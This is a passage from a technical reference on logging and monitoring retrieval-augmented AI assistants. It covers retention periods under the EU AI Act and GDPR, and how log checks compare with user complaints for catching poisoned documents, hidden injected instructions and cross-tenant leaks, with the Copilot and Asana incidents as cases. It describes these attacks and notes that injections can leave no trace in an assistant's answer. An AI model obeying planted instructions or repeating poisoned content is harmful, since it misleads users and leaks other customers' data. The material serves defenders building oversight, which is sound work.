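The operator can reduce the loss by labelling each query with a broad topic before deleting its text. Labels such as "returns" are enough to measure whether a chunk is retrieved for unrelated topics, and they reveal much less than the questions themselves. Keeping each query's vector would preserve more detail, but someone may be able to reconstruct much of the text from it, so the operator should protect and delete vectors under the same rules as text.

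Hashes also don't reliably hide short texts. Someone who has the log and suspects that a manager asked "Is Anna Berg leaving?" can hash that sentence and look for a match. A keyed hash, which mixes a secret key into the calculation, prevents this as long as the key is stored apart from the log. If a shop deletes a former employee's file, a copy stays in the archive of chunk texts unless the deletion software removes it there too.

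OpenTelemetry lets the operator choose what to record. Its opt-in fields include queries, documents, chat messages, and the arguments and results of tool calls, and the convention warns that most of them may contain sensitive information. Queries and documents have separate settings, so an operator can record the documents' IDs and scores without storing what anyone asked, which is close to the second row of the table. The convention also allows software to filter or shorten chat messages.

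Microsoft instead keeps the text of Copilot conversations apart from the audit record. A company can let its security staff see which files Copilot read and require further approval before anyone opens the conversation. It can also set a different retention period for each. This separation slows investigations, because an analyst with only the audit record can see that Copilot fetched a planted file in response to a clerk's question, but not what it told the clerk.

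### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first, listed in Annex III, covers uses such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The second, based on Annex I, covers certain products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. An assistant that answers questions about returning laptops would normally be outside both groups, but one that ranks job applicants, like the target of the white-text résumé attack, would probably be in the first.

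The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The records have to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article doesn't mention retrieved documents. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where the log must include the reference database and the input that led to a match. The provider of an assistant that screens applicants has to work out which events are relevant. There is a good argument for logging the documents behind a recommendation, because a poisoned document would be hard to identify without them.

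Providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change that period, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires, as the Future of Life Institute's copy of the article sets out. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, must also keep their logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. If they use the system in the workplace, they must inform the affected workers and their representatives.

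None of these duties applies yet. The original date for many high-risk systems was August 2, 2026, but the European Union postponed it in an amendment that entered into force on July 27. The amendment left the wording of the three articles alone and set these dates:

| High-risk system | When the logging and retention duties start |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as employment | December 2, 2027 |
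| Annex I products | August 2, 2028 |
| System already in use before its date | Only if its design changes significantly after that date |
| System intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 at the latest, even if it is older and unchanged |

The European Commission can also limit the logging duty for some Annex I products if the law for their sector gives equivalent protection. It has until August 2, 2027 to say which ones.

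If the customer pays for them, Microsoft keeps audit records of non-Microsoft AI applications for 180 days by default. That is slightly too short for the six-month rule, because six calendar months are always at least 181 days. A deployer that relied on those records for a high-risk system would have to export them before they expired.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already covers any assistant whose log can identify a person, and the European Union's amendment to the AI Act confirms that the Act doesn't displace it. The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, but an organisation may collect only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and may keep that data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. An operator that keeps clerks' questions for two years should therefore be able to name an investigation that would need them. The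 AI Act's six-month minimum does little to justify storing full text, because the Act asks for records of relevant events, and IDs and hashes may satisfy that. The changes to the GDPR that the Commission proposed in November 2025 are still under negotiation, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

A retrieval log is also a record of how employees work. The operator needs a legal basis for it, usually a legitimate interest in security, and has to tell staff what it collects and why. A manager who uses the log to count how many questions each clerk asks is using it for a new purpose, which the original justification may not cover. Comparing one clerk's blocked candidates with those of colleagues is closer to the security purpose but is still monitoring a person. The GDPR lets member states add their own employment rules, and the AI Act also allows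 laws that protect workers more strongly, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. In Germany, for example, a works council has a say in systems that can monitor employees' behaviour.

Replacing user IDs with codes reduces the intrusion and leaves the log nearly as useful. The ownership check needs the tenant and the access group, but not the user's name. A reviewer can still see that one coded user probed for supplier prices forty times, and a second person can look up the name once the alert seems justified.

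### How long is long enough

For security purposes, the log should cover the whole exposure window. If an operator discovers a planted page after $W$ days, has kept the last $R$ days of entries, and users retrieved the page at a steady rate, the share of affected requests still in the log is

$$\min\left(1,\frac{R}{W}\right).$$

| Entries kept for | Found after 21 days | Found after 200 days | Found after 400 days |
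|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 100% | 15% | 8% |
| 90 days | 100% | 45% | 23% |
| 6 months (183 days) | 100% | 92% | 46% |
| 13 months (395 days) | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Good measurements of how long poisoned documents stay unnoticed in working assistants are hard to find, so an operator can't just choose the row that covers most cases. The Asana bug, which was an access fault rather than a poisoned document, existed for about a month before the company identified it. A false returns period could go unnoticed for longer, because it looks like a normal answer and some customers would be pleased with it. A poisoned page about a yearly event, such as a tax deadline, might not mislead anyone until the following spring.

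Short retention hinders the search for victims more than the search for the culprit. If people still retrieve the page, yesterday's entry is enough to show that u_60077 added it 200 days ago. With only 30 days of entries, however, the operator can't tell which clerks received the page in the first 170 days, or which page it displaced.

Deleting the text early has a different drawback. If the operator finds the ninety-day page on day 60 and has deleted all text older than 30 days, it can still list the clerks whose prompts contained the page. But it can no longer read the older answers to see which ones were wrong, so it has to send the correction to everyone on the list. For a returns policy, sending a few unnecessary emails is better than keeping months of conversations. A hospital might keep the text longer, because it would need to know exactly what the assistant told each doctor.

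A reasonable starting point for the shop's assistant would be:

| Record | Keep for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text of queries and answers | 30 days | Covers most of the text-based checks |
| Entries with coded user IDs | 6 months | Lets the operator notify affected users |
| The same entries without user IDs | 13 months | Allows comparison with the same season a year earlier |
| Archived chunk text | As long as an entry refers to it, unless the owner has to erase it | Shows what the model read |
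| Evidence from an incident | Until the investigation and any legal claims end | Prevents routine deletion from destroying it |

The operator should set the lock on append-only storage to match these periods. If query text is locked for a year, the operator can't delete it after 30 days. Deleting text also breaks a hash chain that covers it, because the entry's hash changes. If the chain covers a keyed hash of the query instead of the query itself, the operator can delete the text and the chain will still pass the auditor's test. The operator also needs a way to pause automatic deletion, because the amended AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office order the operators it supervises to retain data.

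Finally, deletion can fail without anyone noticing. When Zhang and colleagues tested their own deletion software under crashes and network faults, files remained on the user's device in 3 of 30 runs and on the server in 4 of 30. In the server tests, the user's device sent each deletion request only once, so a lost connection could leave the data in place indefinitely. Those rates come from deliberately difficult conditions, but any operator can apply a simple remedy. The software should repeat each deletion until the storage system confirms it, then search for entries older than the retention limit and report any that remain, including those in backups.

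## How does monitoring compare with waiting for users to complain?

An operator that doesn't read its retrieval log depends on users to notice and report problems. Complaints cost almost nothing to collect, and some include a clear account of what went wrong. But many people may receive a bad answer before one of them complains, and the person harmed may never see the answer.

### What a user can notice

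When the planted returns page reaches the model, the clerk sees a fluent answer giving a ninety-day return window. Only someone who already knows the policy would notice the error, and that person would have had little reason to ask.

The assistant may give no warning either. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tested three AI research agents with poisoned datasets, and the agents gave the poisoned conclusion without a caveat in about half of the runs. Much of their apparent resistance in the other runs came from never retrieving the poisoned data, not from recognising it.

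Hidden instructions can be even harder to notice. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, point out that a successful injection can leave no trace in the assistant's final answer. Someone may later discover a consequence, such as an email that no employee remembers sending, but may not connect it to the assistant.

When one tenant's data leaks to another, the tenant whose data leaked has the strongest reason to complain, but it can't because it doesn't see the leak. If the assistant includes shop_0377's supplier prices in an answer to the clerk at shop_0412, nobody at shop_0377 sees that answer. The clerk may not recognise the prices as another shop's, especially if the model has paraphrased them, and a clerk who does may prefer to keep quiet about having a competitor's prices.

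### How long the first useful complaint takes

A complaint is useful only if several things happen in turn. Somebody gets a bad answer, notices that it is bad, reports it, and reaches a person who understands the report. If $A$ is the number of affected answers a day, and $n$, $r$ and $u$ are the chances of noticing, reporting and being understood, then

$$\text{useful complaints per day} = A \times n \times r \times u.$$

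Suppose an attack affects 50 answers a day, one user in ten notices, one in twenty of those reports it, and support staff understand half of the reports:

$$50 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.125.$$

That is one useful complaint every eight days on average, by which time 400 people have had a bad answer.

It takes an average of 400 bad answers to get one useful complaint, however busy the assistant is, because the number equals $1/(n \times r \times u)$. A busy assistant reaches 400 sooner. If five clerks a week ask about laptop returns, the average wait is 80 weeks. In the earlier example, the ninety-day page produced eleven wrong answers in three weeks. The chance of a useful complaint from those eleven was less than 3%, so it was lucky that a manager noticed the page.

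The wait for a useful complaint can also be much longer than average. If each affected answer has the same independent chance of leading to one, there is a one-in-twenty chance that the first arrives only after more than about 1,200 affected answers, or 24 days at 50 a day.

### Replacing the guesses

The chances above are guesses, but researchers have measured parts of the process. The evidence on noticing is mostly about whether people check an answer at all. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a US survey from May 2025 in which 75% of those who answered the question said they check AI output at least sometimes, while 24% said they rarely or never do. But 11% said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know, and someone with that habit would not check a plausible return period.

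In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded what people did instead of asking them. A browser extension logged the pages that 199 participants opened while answering six questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong half of the time. Of these participants, 82 consulted an outside, non-AI source on every question, and 63 never did. The chatbot's accuracy had no measurable effect on whether they consulted one, and opening more of these pages did not predict a more accurate answer.

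This is a problem for the formula because it treats every bad answer as a new chance of discovery. If the only two clerks who sell laptops never check the chatbot's answers, a hundred more wrong answers may barely raise the chance that anyone notices. The study's participants had a search button beside the chatbot and knew that the extension was tracking them, so clerks at work might check less often than they did.

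The usual measure of user reporting is how often people press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, analysed about 36,000 turns between 372 Google developers and an internal coding assistant. The developers rated 0.6% of the turns. Users of an earlier research chatbot, described in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), gave ratings more often, with a thumbs-down on 2.2% of replies. For nearly nine-tenths of those, users said the reply was nonsensical or off topic. A reply that gives the wrong return period is neither, and only about 0.3% of replies got a thumbs-down for any other reason.

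These rates cover all replies, good and bad, so they don't measure the chance that somebody who has noticed an error will report it. They can roughly substitute for noticing and reporting combined, $n \times r$. No comparable measurement is available for $u$, so every row below keeps the guess that staff understand half of the reports.

| Figures for noticing and reporting | Bad answers before a useful complaint | Wait at 50 a day | Wait at 5 a week |
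|---|---|---|---|
| The original guesses | 400 | 8 days | 80 weeks |
| A more hopeful guess: half notice, and 5% of those report | 80 | 1.6 days | 16 weeks |
| 0.6% rated, as at Google | 333 | 7 days | 67 weeks |
| 2.2% thumbs-down, as in the 2023 chatbot | 91 | 1.8 days | 18 weeks |
| 0.3% thumbs-down, leaving out nonsense and off-topic replies | 667 | 13 days | 133 weeks |

The third row is somewhat optimistic because Google's 0.6% includes praise. The last row is the closest match for a plausible false answer. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which used feedback on Anthropic's assistant Claude, also warns that people who rate answers are a self-selected subset of users. In October 2024, about three-quarters of their ratings were positive. A low share of thumbs-down ratings therefore doesn't show that a low share of answers were wrong.

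### Complaints that nobody files

Users often express dissatisfaction in their next message without pressing a feedback button. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the developers' follow-up messages, and it marked about 7% of all turns as negative, more than ten times the share with any rating. Two of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with 85% of the negative labels. *WildFeedback* (2024) reports signs of dissatisfaction in about 9% of public chatbot conversations that had more than one turn.

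If 7% of requests draw a negative follow-up, an assistant handling 100,000 requests a day would get 7,000 of these messages, too many to read. With the retrieval log, the operator can instead count them for each chunk. At that rate, a chunk used in 200 answers should have about 14 negative follow-ups, so one with 30 is worth checking.

This works only for chunks that the search fetches often. The ninety-day page was fetched for 15 answers, so about one negative follow-up would be normal. One such chunk in twelve would get three or more by chance. The method also misses problems that the user doesn't notice. Nam and colleagues note that a user can be satisfied with an answer that is plausible but subtly wrong.

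### Copilot and the confidential emails

Companies that use Microsoft 365 Copilot can set a policy that keeps emails labelled confidential out of its answers. In early 2026, a coding error let Copilot Chat summarise such emails if they were in a user's Sent Items or Drafts folder.

Users probably found the bug that exposed confidential emails to Copilot. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) and Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* both state that customers first reported it on January 21. Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email*, an excerpt from The Register, says only that customers "are said to have reported" it that day. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* ("first identified") and beSpacific's *Microsoft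 Says Bug Causes Copilot To Summarize Confidential Emails* ("first detected") don't mention who found it, but their wording doesn't rule out a customer report.

The best evidence is the wording of Microsoft's first alert, on February 3, which The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* quotes as "We've received reports of an issue". The same article explains that the January date is less certain because Microsoft added it about a week later, and it may mark either the first user reports or the software update that broke the policy.

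If customers did complain on January 21, thirteen days passed before the advisory. Microsoft identified the coding error and began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the incident, so most of the delay would then have come after users reported the problem, while the company worked out what the reports meant or decided how seriously to take them. This corresponds to a low value of $u$ in the formula.

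The fault was also hard to notice. A specialist in these products, who wrote the Office 365 for IT Pros article, worked in an affected organisation but learned of the fault from a reader's comment.

A customer could have searched its Copilot audit records for successful reads of emails with the confidential label, but the records may not have contained those reads. Microsoft (2025) warned in its notice about the email control that the preview version did not support alerts or audit records, and it is unclear whether that was still true in January. Microsoft says that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, so the ownership check would have found nothing.

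A scheduled test would have avoided the uncertainty about the records. The Office 365 for IT Pros author sent an email about an invented "Project Bunny" with the confidential label, then asked Copilot about it. The policy was working, so Copilot replied that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the content. The test email goes to the Sent Items folder, so a company running this test every morning would probably have caught the fault within a day.

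### Asana's connector

Asana released its connector for outside AI tools on May 1, 2025, apparently with the bug already in it, and identified the bug on June 4, so the exposure window was about 34 days. Asana took the connector offline and, according to UpGuard, notified customers on June 16. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that roughly 1,000 of more than 130,000 paying customers were affected.

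The figure of 1,000 companies may overstate the leak. UpGuard reports that Asana notified every customer with a user of the connector, and that nothing indicated anyone had viewed another company's data. The figure may therefore count all the companies at risk, in which case the number whose data reached somebody else is unknown.

How Asana found the bug is also unknown. Two security vendors have published accounts, and they conflict:

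- Adversa AI states that Asana's own engineers found it on June 4 "via anomaly monitoring".
- PointGuard AI's *Asana AI Feature Exposes Cross-Tenant Data via Logic Flaw* states that users had noticed other organisations' content in AI-generated summaries, and that reports emerged in late May.

Both accounts contain doubtful details. PointGuard AI expands MCP, the protocol the connector uses, as "multi-customer processing", when it stands for Model Context Protocol. Adversa AI lists Spotify, Uber and Airbnb among the affected companies, but TechRadar mentions them only as reported Asana customers. The Asana statements quoted by UpGuard don't explain how the problem was discovered, and Lyons, reporting for The Register, notes that Asana's incident report gave no details of the coding error. The case therefore can't count as a success for either monitoring or complaints.

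An ownership check could have found the first cross-organisation result on the day it happened, if the log recorded which organisation owned each task and project. It could also have narrowed the 1,000 to the companies whose data had actually reached another organisation. If Adversa AI is right that the connector failed to recheck the tenant for cached responses, the check would have needed to cover cache hits too. Asana had some records, since it let customers request logs for their connector users. But it also relied on customers for part of the search, asking them to look through what they had received and delete anything that wasn't theirs.

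### A document that may not exist

In September 2026, a user of the AI product Instinct reported what appeared to be a stranger's document. The user had no way to tell whether it had leaked from someone else's account or the model had invented it, because a language model can make up a convincing letter with a name, an address and an account number.

An operator with a complete log can usually get further. It finds the request and compares the chunks in the prompt with the text the user saw:

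| What the operator finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A chunk with the same text and another owner | A leak |
| No such chunk in the prompt, but the document exists in another customer's account | A leak by a route that the log missed, such as a cache |
| No such chunk, and no such document anywhere in the store | Invention, text the model memorised in training, or a document that somebody has since deleted |
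| No log entry for the request | A logging fault, so the question stays open |

The cause in the Instinct case is still conjecture. The third row shows that even a good log may leave some doubt, though a match in the first row would be strong evidence of a leak.

### Where complaints do better

Users can report some errors that log checks miss. For example, the search may fetch two correct chunks, one about laptops and one about tablets, and the model may give the tablet rule for a laptop. Every owner, source and hash in the log is correct. A clerk who remembers the laptop rule can still report the answer, even though no engineer wrote a check for that mistake.

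Having another model read the conversations may not replace user reports. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) uses two kinds of prompt to improve a model's answers, one that includes a person's feedback and one with only the conversation. The paper argues that the feedback contains information a model can't detect by itself.

Users can also report problems when logging fails. Until Microsoft fixed a fault in Copilot's audit logging in August 2025, a search of the audit log could miss files that Copilot had read, but a user who saw the wrong file could still have called the help desk.

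The two methods have different blind spots, as the next table shows for the problems in this reference:

| Problem | Log monitoring | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Another tenant's chunk in a prompt | Minutes, if the owner and tenant values are right | Only if the reader recognises it and speaks up |
| Hidden instruction | Minutes if a detector knows the pattern, but among many false flags | Possibly never |
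| Hub that affects many unrelated answers | At the next scan | Probably days, because many people see the answers |
| One plausible false page | Often never, unless someone has to approve new pages | Months, or one day if the answer reaches somebody who knows the policy |
| Error by the model with correct chunks | Nothing to find | The main way to learn of it |

The fourth row matters most for the shop. The ninety-day page passes nearly all the retrieval tests, but the manager would recognise the mistake at once. The operator can therefore send the manager a few answers each week that relied on newly added pages. If the manager reviews all of them and always spots and reports a mistake, $n$ and $r$ are both close to one for those answers, and the wait no longer depends on which clerk asked.

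### From a complaint to a log search

A complaint without a request ID can be hard to use. For example, if a clerk calls on Friday to say that the assistant "got returns wrong" earlier in the week, support staff have to work out which conversation the clerk means, and they may find several that fit.

A "Report this answer" button can attach the ID automatically. Suppose the clerk presses it under the answer from 14:07 on December 1 and types "My manager says it's 30 days". The operator receives the report with the ID req_7f3a91c2 and can run the same two queries as after an alert. The first traces that ID back to the ninety-day page. Once the shop confirms that thirty days is correct, the second uses the page's hash to find the other answers. The complaint alone corrects one answer, but with the log the operator can find all nine clerks who received a wrong one.

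The ID also shortens the wait for a useful complaint. If it raises the share of reports that staff understand from 50% to 90%, the average wait in the first example falls from eight days to about four and a half, and the number of affected answers falls from 400 to about 220. Because the factors multiply, doubling the share of users who report errors would halve the wait. Making the button easier to find may be the easiest way to raise that share.

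Several weak complaints can also point to one document. The query below assumes that the operator saves reports in a table called `complaints`. It lists every chunk that was available to the model in complaints from at least two users:

```sql
SELECT c.sha256, c.source, c.uploader,
       COUNT(DISTINCT p.id)   AS complaints,
       COUNT(DISTINCT p.user) AS users
FROM complaints AS p
JOIN answers AS a
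  ON a.request = p.request
JOIN log_chunks AS c
  ON c.session = a.session
 AND c.time   <= a.time
WHERE c.in_prompt
  AND p.time >= :since
GROUP BY c.sha256, c.source, c.uploader
HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT p.user) >= 2
ORDER BY users DESC;
```

Chunks that are in many prompts will appear near the top of the list, so the operator should divide each count by the number of answers whose prompts included the chunk, then start with the highest rates. Requiring two different users prevents one person with a grudge, or one stolen login, from putting a true document on the list, though an attacker with two logins could still do so.

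When a user reports seeing another company's data, the operator should immediately check who owns the retrieved chunks, without waiting for a second complaint. If the chunks all belong to the user's own company, the operator should look at caches and saved conversations.

### Direct comparisons

No published study appears to have directly compared log monitoring with user complaints for detecting poisoned documents, hidden instructions or cross-tenant retrieval. The nearest evidence is about ordinary faults in cloud services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024 and recorded whether a person or an automatic monitor reported each one.

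| Measure | Automatic monitors | People |
|---|---|---|
| Share of generative AI incidents reported | 61.7% | 38.3% |
| Share of incidents in other cloud services | 86.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among generative AI reports | 11.0% | 6.6% |
| Generative AI incidents that had to change teams | 9.3% | 14.3% |

People reported a much larger share of generative AI incidents than of other incidents. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to immature monitoring, because many of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and many used monitors adapted from tools for other kinds of service. Users often reported incidents in which a model ran normally but returned bad output. Of the incidents in the study, these are the most similar to a wrong answer caused by a poisoned document.

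Engineers resolved incidents faster when monitors had found them than when people had reported them. A monitor's alert often named the failing service and linked to a troubleshooting guide, whereas a person's report more often went to the wrong team first. But monitors may also find faults that are easier to fix, such as an expired key, so the study can't show how much of the difference comes from the method of detection.

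These figures don't apply directly to retrieval logs. "People" in the study includes Microsoft's engineers as well as its customers, so 38.3% is not the share from user complaints alone. The monitors tracked measures such as failure rates, which are much easier to measure than whether a document is false. An 11% false alarm rate would be excellent for an injection detector. In the earlier example, with 20 malicious chunks in a million, about 98% of the flags were false.

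An operator can collect better evidence from its own system by recording, for every confirmed incident, when the fault began, when the first log alert fired, and when the first complaint arrived. It should include incidents that only one method found. After a year or two, those dates would show how long faults went undetected and which method found each kind first.
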